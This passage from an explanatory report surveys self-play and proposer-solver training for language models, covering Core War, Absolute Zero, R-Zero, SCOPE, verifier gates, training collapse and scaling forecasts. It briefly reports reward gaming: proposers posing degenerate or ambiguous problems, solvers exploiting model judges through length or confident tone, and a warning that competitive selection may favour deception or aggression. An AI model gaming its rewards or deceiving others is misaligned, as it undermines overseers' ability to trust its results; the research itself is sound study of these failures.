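Self-play also failed without a correction for the advantage some roles have. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good moves. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the results for each role in each game, and rewarded the model for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its benchmark average fell from 44 to 40.

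### Programs that compete in Core War

The players can also be programs that a language model writes. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The computer executes one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last one running wins. Memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can crash a rival by overwriting its code. It can also copy itself elsewhere in memory or search for its rival before attacking.

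GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote warriors and suggested changes to them. The search grouped the warriors by how much memory they used and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best one in each group, so weak but unusual warriors could survive as starting points for better ones. The language model's weights never changed, so only the warriors improved.

In a first experiment, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89 percent of these warriors, but a single specialist beat or tied with only 28 percent on average, which shows clear over-specialisation.

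The main experiment ran in rounds, and each new warrior had to beat champions from earlier rounds. In some runs it faced only the latest champion, and in others as many as ten. Over 96 runs for each setting, later warriors beat or tied a growing share of 317 human warriors they had not trained against. One warrior beat 80 percent of the human warriors.

The warriors both cycled and converged. Kumar and colleagues found 77 percent fewer three-way cycles when warriors trained against up to ten past champions than when they trained against only the latest one. But warriors became more general even with one opponent, so the cycles did not prevent progress. One possible reason is that every search started from all the earlier champions, even when it tested new warriors against only one, so it could reuse old code that the current opponent did not test.

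Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more similarly against the human warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. This fits the spinning-top hypothesis, in which styles narrow as skill rises. But part of the convergence may come from the measure, because two warriors that beat nearly everybody must have similar results however differently they play. The trend was also weak, and if it continued along the researchers' fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

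### Why proposers aim for middling difficulty

A proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails could set impossible problems, as the adversary did when it walled off the goal in a maze. Most systems therefore let the solver try each problem several times and base the proposer's reward on the *solve rate* $s$, the share of attempts that succeed.

Both extremes are useless because of how the solver learns. A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is $s$, so a right answer is $1-s$ above the average and a wrong one is $s$ below it. Training makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

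- If the solver succeeds 0 percent of the time, every answer scores 0 and so does the average. No answer stands out, and the solver learns nothing.
- At 50 percent, right answers are 0.5 above the average and wrong ones 0.5 below it, so training has a clear direction.
- At 100 percent, every answer scores 1 and so does the average. Again the solver learns nothing.

The average squared difference is $s(1-s)$, which is largest when $s$ is 50 percent. GRPO usually also divides the differences by their spread. This strengthens a weak signal, but there is still no signal when all the answers score the same.

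One common reward, which *CompassPlay* (2026) gives as the standard example, is

$$r = 1 - s \quad \text{if } 0 < s < 1, \qquad r = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Another peaks in the middle:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

With eight attempts per problem, they compare as follows:

| Solve rate | Reward that favours hard problems | Reward that peaks in the middle | Solver's signal, $s(1-s)$ |
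|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward is highest for problems that the solver almost always fails, so a lucky guess can produce a high reward. Suppose the solver cannot work out a problem, but each guess has a 5 percent chance of being right. In eight attempts, it will guess right at least once about a third of the time, and the proposer's reward will then usually be 0.875.

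Neither reward measures whether the solver learns anything from a problem. A proposer could set the multiplication of two long numbers, add digits until the solver succeeded half the time, and repeat the process later. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer according to how its problems change the solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) scores the structure of each problem by comparing it with problems that the solver currently finds moderately hard. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

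### Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SCOPE

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, anchored the loop to a Python interpreter. Their proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees only part of this information and has to work out the rest. There are three kinds of problem:

- *Deduction*: predict the output from the program and the input.
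- *Abduction*: find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- *Induction*: write a program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, then pass a test on hidden examples.

One model both writes the problems and solves them. The reward for writing problems favours hard ones, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The prompt for writing a new problem includes a few of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

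A 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen2.5 family improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on code benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths. Its combined average, 50.4, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. On maths alone, a model trained on 484,000 human problems did better, scoring 45.8. The combined gain grew with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

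*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter. Two copies of a model take turns training, one as a Challenger that writes questions and the other as a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match that answer.

The Solver's attempts can agree on a wrong answer. If half of them make the same mistake and none are right, the true solve rate is 0 percent, yet the Challenger earns the full reward and the Solver then trains to repeat the mistake. An ambiguous question can also earn a high reward by splitting the answers. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the share of official answers that were correct fell from 79 percent in the first iteration to 63 percent in the third, as the questions got harder.

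R-Zero still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score across seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, according to a comparison in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). It also raised Qwen3-8B-Base's scores outside maths by an average of 3.8 points after three iterations.

Essays and research reports have no single right answer that a program could check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to such tasks, using three copies of one model. The Challenger reads a document and writes a task about it. The Judge, which never trains, uses the document to write a *rubric*, a list of three to five criteria for a good answer. The Solver does not see the document, so it has to search a collection of texts. The Judge marks the Solver's answer against each criterion. The Challenger earns the most reward when the average score is 0.5, and the Solver skips tasks that score below 0.2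 or above 0.8.

SCOPE raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on eight open-ended benchmarks from 24.4 to 34.8. The gains were largest on research tasks, at 11.1 points on average, and smaller on creative writing, at 4.3. SCOPE did as well as or better than training on about 9,000 selected prompts with rubrics from a much stronger model.

In SCOPE, Kwan and colleagues also ran a control that most demonstrations of autocurricula lack, in which they froze the Challenger but kept training the Solver. The Solver gained at most 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the full system. Its average score on the frozen Challenger's tasks rose to 0.71, so those tasks had become too easy for it. Continuing to train the Challenger therefore made the Solver's gain several times larger.

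A similar test of Absolute Zero gave a much smaller difference. Without training for the proposer's role, the 7-billion-parameter general model still reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. But that proposer shared its weights with the solver, so it kept changing as the solver learned instead of staying frozen. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that proposers need to keep up with solvers but may not always need their own reward.

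### How the gains end

Most published gains come within a few rounds, and longer runs often lose some of them. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, repeatedly trained two maths models on their own answers. By the third iteration, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further iterations brought little improvement or made them worse. One of the SCOPE models was still improving after six iterations, having risen from 37.7 to 44.8, though its gains shrank each time.

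*R-Diverse* attributes R-Zero's decline to repetition. R-Zero penalises the Challenger for writing similar questions within a batch, and this penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. Li and colleagues also compared the questions with those from earlier iterations, and translated each one into a short program to identify the method needed to solve it. A question about chickens and rabbits, for example, can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. Repetition rose on these measures.

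One remedy is to keep a memory of all past questions. The Challenger loses reward when its new questions resemble old ones, and old questions make up 30 percent of the Solver's training data. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 50.7 on maths after three iterations and 52.6 after five, whereas R-Zero usually levelled off or declined after three.

The recurrence resembles strategic cycling in that nothing stops the Challenger from returning to old types of question once they leave the current batch. A memory of past questions helps, much as stored opponents do in a game. But the payoffs contain no cycle that would force problem types to recur. A solver can learn both algebra and geometry, whereas no single move beats both rock and scissors. If the Solver kept every skill, its answers to old types of question would agree and the Challenger would get no reward for asking them. An old type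 can keep producing reward only if the Solver has forgotten it, never mastered it, or faces harder or more ambiguous versions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measured how much each round of R-Zero added to the one before. After round $t-1$, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, $D_{t-1}$. They then measured how badly it predicted the text of each round, with $\bar\ell$ as the average error per token. The *learnable information gain* of round $t$ is

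$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the new round contains the same sort of text as the old one, the small model predicts both equally well and the gain is zero. In a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a decline began in round 9. Other warning signs, such as the variety of words in the output, fluctuated without a clear signal.

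This measure also helps to distinguish cycling from settling down. If a proposer rotated through algebra, geometry and probability, each round would differ from the previous one, so the gain would stay positive even though the proposer eventually produced nothing new. R-Zero's gain stayed close to zero, which suggests that successive rounds had become alike. This evidence is not conclusive, because the gain can also be zero when questions change and become more uniform at the same time. A positive gain does not guarantee progress either, since gibberish would also be hard to predict.

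Proposers can also run out of suitable problems. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a model to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself. It learned quickly for 160 steps while new problems kept arriving, then more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old ones, and then stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of its proposals entered the training set. Stronger models may also produce a narrow range of queries. Yu and colleagues asked several of them for 1,000 queries without giving examples, and estimated the effective number of distinct kinds of query at 12 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11 for GPT-5.5. Examples drawn from a whole dataset raised the figure to 29 in their best test.

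Performance can also collapse without a proposer. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed collection of programming problems with an automatic code grader. In one 200-step run, the model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. Repeated runs of ten 20-step stages showed the same pattern of rises and falls. The average success rate at the end was higher with GRPO (20.7 percent) than with a simpler training rule (11.8 percent), but under both rules the rate typically fell about 17 points from its peak by the end of each stage.

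Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to a few brittle ones. The problems never changed, so strategic cycling cannot be the cause. A rise and fall in a proposer–solver system is therefore weak evidence of cycling unless the same solver stays stable on a fixed set of problems.

### What the verifier contributes

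A verifier can filter the problems that enter the training set as well as determine which answers receive a reward. Pu and colleagues tested these uses separately. Their *gate* ran each proposed program twice and rejected it if it crashed or gave two different outputs. They also varied the rewards, which in some runs depended on the program's real output. In others, the solver received a higher reward when its 16 answers agreed with one another, and the proposer relied on its own guess at the output.

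They repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The main results were:

| Gate | Basis of the rewards | Python accuracy | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real outputs | 71% | 61% |
| On | The model's own answers | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real outputs | 0.2% | 50% |
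| Off | The model's own answers | 0.7% | 18% |

The model improved with the gate on, even when nobody checked its answers, but without the gate its Python accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward tested.

Without a gate, the two kinds of reward failed in different ways. A solver rewarded for agreement among its answers can give the same wrong answer 16 times and receive full reward. A solver rewarded for matching real outputs avoids this problem, but its proposer gets more reward when the solver fails, and nobody can reliably predict the output of a program that depends on a random ordering. Such programs filled the training set and left the solver with nothing to learn. They were impossible to write in the invented language, and training on real outputs there left accuracy near its starting point. In both failures the model stays stuck instead of cycling through strategies, so the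 cause is a faulty reward or bad data.

Letting some faulty programs through the gate can do damage that isn't visible at first. When Pu and colleagues let through 20 percent of them, accuracy on new Python problems was 65 percent, close to the 67 percent with a strict gate. When they let through 40 percent, accuracy was 0.4 percent, yet an average over several kinds of test still looked normal.

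The main systems differ in how much of the checking happens outside the model:

| System | What checks the problem | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | The rules of the game | The result of the game |
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | The same interpreter |
| *CompassPlay* | Python or the proof checker Lean | The same tool |
| SCOPE | A frozen copy of the model, using a document | The same copy, using a rubric |
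| R-Zero | How far the model's answers agree | The model's most common answer |

Interpreters and proof checkers reliably check whether a solution is correct, but not whether the problem is worth solving. A proof checker, for example, accepts a correct proof of a pointless theorem. Pu and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who found that a proposer exploited its reward by posing degenerate problems, and who added a third role, a guide, to score each problem's relevance.

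A collection of documents instead supplies subject matter that the model did not invent. *Dr. Zero* (2026) used a proposer and a solver to train agents that answer questions by searching, and the agents matched or outperformed strong agents trained on human-selected questions. In SCOPE, the documents also make the Judge better informed than the Solver. But the Judge is still a model, and the Solver can learn to exploit it. Training collapsed by the third iteration when Kwan and colleagues removed either the checks on task quality or the penalty for long answers.

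This weakness is common among model judges. Yu and colleagues collected 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone made the worse answer look better. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer in 54 percent of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 in only 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With a rubric, both models reached 75 percent. The rubric also mattered more than the marking in SCOPE, where a weaker rubric writer lowered results by 2.8 points on average, while a stronger marker made little difference.

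Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was strongest where the verifier was strongest, with formal checkers at the top and a model's self-assessment at the bottom. The comparison is confounded because the tasks with strong verifiers are mostly code and mathematics, where models may also have more useful knowledge. A strong verifier also does not guarantee improvement. Lin's model collapsed despite its code grader, while one of SCOPE's models kept improving for six iterations with only a frozen copy of the original model as its judge.

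### New ability or better use of pretraining

A model that scores higher after self-play may have learned something new, or it may be using what it learned in pretraining more consistently. Several results favour the second explanation.

The gains in SPIRAL came from very simple games. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, and Kuhn poker uses three cards. Four hundred training steps on such games seem unlikely to teach olympiad mathematics, but they could teach a model to consider cases one at a time and check the consequences. Liu and colleagues used another model to look for this habit and found it in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the maths solutions late in training. Models already tuned to follow instructions or to reason gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with 8 to 10 for the others. This difference is consistent with self-play mostly teaching habits that other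 training can also teach.

Absolute Zero offers a similar comparison. After self-play, the general Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 46.8 on code and maths, while the developer's own instruction-tuned version, which had no such self-play, averaged 46.7. The coding model reached 50.4 after self-play, but Zhao and colleagues give no instruction-tuned version of it for comparison.

The most direct evidence comes from a solver that Pu and colleagues rewarded for agreeing with itself. This reward contained no information about which answer was right and could only make the model's most common answers more common, yet accuracy on Python programs rose from 14 to 67 percent. Most of that ability must have been present before training. A reward based on real outputs added just 4 more points. But in the invented language, which the model had never seen, accuracy rose by only 7 or 8 points. Even this gain may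 not be wholly new knowledge, because the language's operations, such as addition and taking a maximum, are familiar.

But better use of old knowledge can become new ability if it accumulates. Suppose a model finds a trick in 1 of 100 attempts, and a harder problem needs both that trick and a second, equally rare one. If the two are independent, the model solves the harder problem once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. Training on easier problems with a reliable verifier can make the first trick routine. The model then solves the harder problem about once in 100 attempts and can start to learn the second trick. This is a small example of the autocurriculum argument, which requires a proposer that keeps supplying the next problem. The early plateaus in R-Zero and in Pu and colleagues' experiments suggest that their proposers did not do so for long.

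Search is another way to get beyond what a model can do directly, as in Core War. Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7 percent of the human-written warriors on average. A search that tested the same model's changes and kept the best ones produced a warrior that beat 80 percent, though the model itself learned nothing.

The published experiments may also understate what self-play can do. The models trained in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest systems have. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories publish about their practice, of which Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is an example. A plateau in a small open model is therefore weak evidence about where one of the strongest systems would stop improving.

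A better test of new ability would be to give the original model thousands of attempts at each problem and look for problems that only the trained model solves. The benchmark results for Absolute Zero and R-Diverse are mostly based on a single answer to each problem, or an average over several. Such scores rise whether a model has learned to solve a problem for the first time or now reliably solves one it used to get wrong half the time.

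## Predicting capability gains from self-play and multi-agent training

A laboratory planning to use ten times as much compute in its next self-play run might want to predict any of four results: the agent's rating against its peers, how hard it is to exploit, how well it does on outside tasks, or how many different skills it has. One can improve without the others. KataGo reached a superhuman rating but remained vulnerable to a simple attack, and the hide-and-seek agents developed six strategies in turn but gained little on other tasks. Nearly all the evidence that self-play gains are predictable concerns ratings.

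### Ratings that rise in a straight line

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine. On every board, the highest rating reached with a given amount of training compute starts flat near random play, rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. During the rise, ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo points. Each one-step increase in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also used the curves from small boards to predict those for larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as the fit included more boards.

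If agents $i$ and $j$ trained with resources $X_i$ and $X_j$, a straight line of this kind means that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + (X_j/X_i)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase, divided by 400. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same relation in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. It held for compute, and also for network size when the agents trained for long enough.

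| Game | What increases | $\alpha$ | Elo gain per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Compute | About 1.3 | About 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Compute | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Network size | 0.88, 0.87 | About 350 | 65% |
| A lottery | Number of tickets | 1 | 400 | 67% |

In the lottery, each player draws as many random numbers as it has tickets, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many tickets as its opponent wins two times in three. Jones noticed that Hex comes close to this and suggested that each agent might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though the resemblance could be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same 400 points as a baseline for language-model agents, because a steeper line means extra compute achieves more than repeated independent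 attempts would.

Agents trained in the same way might share a few strategies, and ratings based on games among themselves would then poorly predict their results against other opponents. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four, for which a perfect solver exists. They weakened the solver by various amounts and rated their agents only on games against these weakened versions. The exponent for network size was almost the same as when the agents were rated against one another. The agents' ratings stopped rising only within about 10 Elo points of the perfect solver's.

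### How far the lines extend

AlphaZero's network was much smaller than the optimal size for its training budget according to these results. Neumann and Gros suggested that, if their relation also applied to chess and Go, a network up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training time.

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a board. Ratings rose steadily with network size and then abruptly fell, which is a reason for caution in predicting gains from network size. Perfect play did not cause the drop, because Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings.

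In both games, captures gradually empty the board, so the same few endings keep recurring. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately and openings less accurately, although openings matter far more to the result. The largest network learned about openings and then forgot some of what it had learned. Nobody could have predicted this reversal from the smaller networks' ratings alone.

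Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise earlier studies for not testing whether their fitted laws predict larger runs. Jones had used results on small boards to predict performance on large ones, but had not used results from small training budgets to predict performance at large ones. Zheng and colleagues predicted across training budgets in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They converted the scores to Elo ratings by treating each game level as a match won by the agent with the higher score.

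A line fitted to runs of up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations and extended a hundredfold overestimated the final rating by about 80 points in both games. An error of that size means predicting a 61 percent win rate against an opponent who turns out to be evenly matched. Lines fitted to the average game score were much less accurate, even when extended only tenfold. The agents in these tests had no learning opponents, so self-play could be harder to predict.

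In Craftax, the overall trend was also good, but a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one at a stage when the agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies. Zheng and colleagues conclude that some environments may have no scaling law. They also warn that a rating within a closed group of agents doesn't directly measure performance on the task.

### Extending a curve into a cyclic game

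Hex, Connect Four and Pentago have perfect players, and ratings in these experiments behaved much as they would in a transitive game. The same method can fail badly in games where playing style matters more.

Suppose the agent in the skill-and-style example gains skill instead of losing it. Each new version uses ten times as much compute as the last, which adds 100 Elo points of skill, and its change of style adds another 150 against the previous version, for a lead of 250. Adding up three of these steps predicts that the fourth version leads the first by 750 points, an expected score of 99 percent. But the fourth version has the same style as the first, so its actual lead is only the 300 points from skill, an expected score of 85 percent.

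A full tournament would reveal the error after three steps but not after one. The importance of style may also change as agents improve. If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, a line fitted to beginners could fail at intermediate skill, where cycles are most common. In a purely cyclic game, no amount of compute improves an agent's average result against all opponents, though it may still make the agent less exploitable.

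A flat curve is ambiguous too. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), a self-play agent that plans race strategy trained for 12,000 episodes but converged within the first 2,000. Such a plateau could mean that the agent has found the best strategy, or only that it has nothing left to learn from its stored opponents.

### Why new strategies are hard to date

In hide-and-seek, the gaps between successive major discoveries were about 75 million, 10 million and 270 million episodes. A forecaster could not have predicted the third gap from the first two.

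Small errors in estimating how likely an agent is to take each action can also cause large errors in predicting when it will discover a strategy. Suppose a strategy is rewarded only after five unusual actions in a row, and an untrained agent is estimated to take each one with a probability of 10 percent. It would then succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If the true probability is 5 percent, it would succeed about once in 3.2 million, so the discovery would take about 32 times as many attempts as predicted.

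Ratings are easier to predict because they combine many skills. According to one theory of language models, a network learns separate skills in order of how often it needs them. Each skill may appear suddenly, but overall performance still improves smoothly if there are enough skills. Neumann and Gros found partial support for this in AlphaZero agents, which evaluated common positions most accurately even though these were harder to solve by search than rare ones. The agents' accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, without the sharp boundary that the theory predicts.

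If agents learn common situations first, they may take a very long time to learn an important but rare one. KataGo's failure to defend its rings of stones fits this pattern, since opponents who play normally seldom attack them.

### What a forecast should depend on

These failures suggest five conditions to check before extending a curve:

| Condition | A way to check it | What goes wrong otherwise |
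|---|---|---|
| The task is nearly transitive at the agents' present level | Compare gains over the last version with gains over much older versions and agents from other runs | Gains at each step do not add up |
| The opponents cover the task well | Train new attackers against a frozen agent | The rating rises but the agent stays exploitable |
| Any ceiling is still far away | Compare the agent with a perfect or much stronger player | The line flattens |
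| An outside check exists | Use hidden problems or opponents that played no part in training | Nobody can tell progress from a change of style |
| The skills transfer | Test other tasks at several points during training | The forecast applies only to the training game |

A forecast of ratings depends mainly on how transitive the game is and how high its skill ceiling is, while a forecast of exploitability depends most on how much of the strategy space training covers. A forecast of performance on outside tasks also needs evidence that skills transfer to them. The range of skills agents will learn is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what the environment permits and on whether opponents make each skill worth learning.

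VentureBeat describes Google research in which agents learned to cooperate and did best when they trained with a diverse pool of other agents. They also did better when they received no information about their opponents and had to work out how to respond. In slides on a system called MARSHAL, NICS-efc Lab (2026) concludes that self-play in strategic games gave language models reasoning skills that generalise to other multi-agent systems. In SPIRAL, the benefit depended heavily on the model's earlier training, so forecasters should measure transfer for each model instead of assuming it.

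### A proposer and solver with a proof checker

In a hypothetical programme, one model proposes mathematical statements, another tries to prove them, and a proof checker tests whether each proof is valid.

Self-play in theorem proving meets most of the conditions. Learning to prove one theorem doesn't require the solver to become worse at another, so the task is close to transitive, although the network may still forget. Such a programme is unlikely to exhaust mathematics soon. The checker's result doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof, and researchers can keep a set of theorems hidden to measure progress.

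The programme's weak point is coverage, because the checker cannot make the proposer explore new areas of mathematics, and the proposers in earlier language-model experiments soon began to repeat themselves. The programme should still produce real gains on hidden theorems, probably fast at first as the solver makes better use of what it learned in pretraining. Later gains should depend on whether the proposer keeps finding new problems just within the solver's reach.

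A laboratory could plot the solver's results on the hidden theorems against compute and extrapolate to ten times as much compute. If the proposals stop changing, it should expect a plateau, even though plenty of mathematics remains. If they keep changing, the solver could in time prove theorems that the original model could not prove in any realistic number of attempts. The date of any particular proof would still be very uncertain. The gains are likely to transfer to other formal proofs, but the claim that they transfer to tasks such as legal advice would need separate evidence.

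### Negotiation with the opponent as the only judge

In a second hypothetical programme, two copies of a model negotiate, and each is judged only by what it can get the other to accept.

The difficulty appears in a simple game where two players divide 10 coins by each demanding a whole number from 1 to 9. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. The best response to a demand of 8 is 2, and the best response to 2 is 8. If a learner starts with either demand and always trains a best response to its previous version, it will alternate between the two forever. If it starts with 5, it will stay there.

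A single skill number can't describe these policies, because their results depend on the opponent. If training teaches an agent to demand 5 of the 10 coins, it gets half the coins in every game against its copies but nothing against an unfamiliar opponent that insists on 6. Similarly, a model that negotiates in words could learn arguments that persuade only its copies.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that training a negotiator against too narrow a range of tactics can lead to "catastrophic overconfidence" in high-stakes negotiations. They also cite an experiment in which repeated play and self-critique made language models more aggressive bargainers.

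We should therefore expect this programme's agents to improve quickly against their own training partners, then either settle into a fixed convention or keep changing tactics. The programme's internal ratings would give no basis for predicting better deals with people. A forecast would be possible if the agents trained with varied partners and were regularly tested with people who had no part in training, and those tests would provide the outside check that the programme lacked.

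### Whether competition leads to superhuman ability

Self-play has already produced capability gains in Go and chess, and some developers expect related methods to work much more widely. Odyssey's *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* calls worlds with many agents the most reliable known source of open-ended learning, and cites hide-and-seek as an example. Odyssey builds such worlds, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Ineffable Intelligence, which is betting on reinforcement learning, raised a seed round of $1.1 billion, the largest in Europe, according to Kahn. One of its new cofounders is Wojciech Czarnecki, lead author of the spinning-top paper.

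The best argument for this view is that an autocurriculum is not limited to what people already know. Hughes and colleagues go further and consider open-endedness essential to superhuman intelligence.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue, by contrast, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". On this view, agents that learn only from one another will eventually run out of things to learn from their simulator. The early plateaus in language-model self-play are consistent with this, though they often have more specific causes.

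Much of the disagreement depends on how completely the rules of the training environment describe the task. In Go and formal mathematics they describe it completely, so a program can check its results without contact with the physical world. Sutton and Javed's objection is weak there. It is much stronger for negotiation or laboratory science, where a simulator only approximates the task and agents may learn its errors.

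Hammond and colleagues take the first view seriously and see danger in it. They describe autocurricula as a *selection pressure*, a force that determines which behaviours survive. The process could continue after companies release the agents, and because it could be open-ended, they consider its results potentially unpredictable in principle. That is too pessimistic about ratings, given the straight lines in board games, but reasonable about particular strategies. In their main example, hide-and-seek, the agents' strategies surprised the designers, but progress stopped after six stages.

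They also expect competition to affect how agents treat others. Selecting agents for outperforming their rivals may favour aggression or deception, though the outcome can depend heavily on the starting model. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, populations of language models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 populations began at around 70 percent and declined, while Gemini populations often fell below 60 percent.

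### Training agents and deploying them in teams

*Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on September 1, 2026, and that they solved it in 88 hours. These agents already had their skills, so the result shows how much such a team can do, but not that competition between learners creates new ability.

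The lottery is a useful baseline for these teams. If 10,000 agents attempt a task independently and somebody can recognise the best attempt, that attempt has odds of 10,000 to 1 of beating a single agent's, which is a lead of 1,600 Elo points. Working together helps only if the team does better than this, and the benefit is the difference.

Zou (2026) made a similar comparison in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. Teams used a few dozen practice problems to learn ways of organising their discussions, which they then applied to new benchmarks. They averaged 66.7 percent on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 48.8 percent for their strongest member. That member reached 58.7 percent when given as much compute as the whole team, so more than half of the team's advantage could have come from compute alone. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained most where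 they could recognise correct reasoning once a member produced it, so an outside check seems to matter for teams as well as for self-play.

Several writers at Google see such teams as a route to more advanced AI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that human-level AI itself may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any one model. Neither path requires the agents to train against one another.

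Hammond and colleagues also distinguish abilities that an individual acquires through competition from *emergent capabilities*, which belong only to a group. For example, narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. They acknowledge that this part of their analysis is speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example of advanced AI agents forming a collective with its own goals and abilities.

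Developers can also train agents to work as a team. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) demonstrates this with four copies of a very small language model. Each copy holds a number from 1 to 99, and the team has to exchange messages and submit all four numbers in order. The team earns a shared reward, minus a penalty for the length of its messages. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), the team's success rate rose from 7 to 82 percent over 75 updates, while its messages became 37 percent shorter. An untrained team that made eight attempts and kept the best succeeded only 37.5 percent of the time, while using about 13 times as much text. Because the agents had no opponent, their progress is evidence for cooperative training and not for an arms race.
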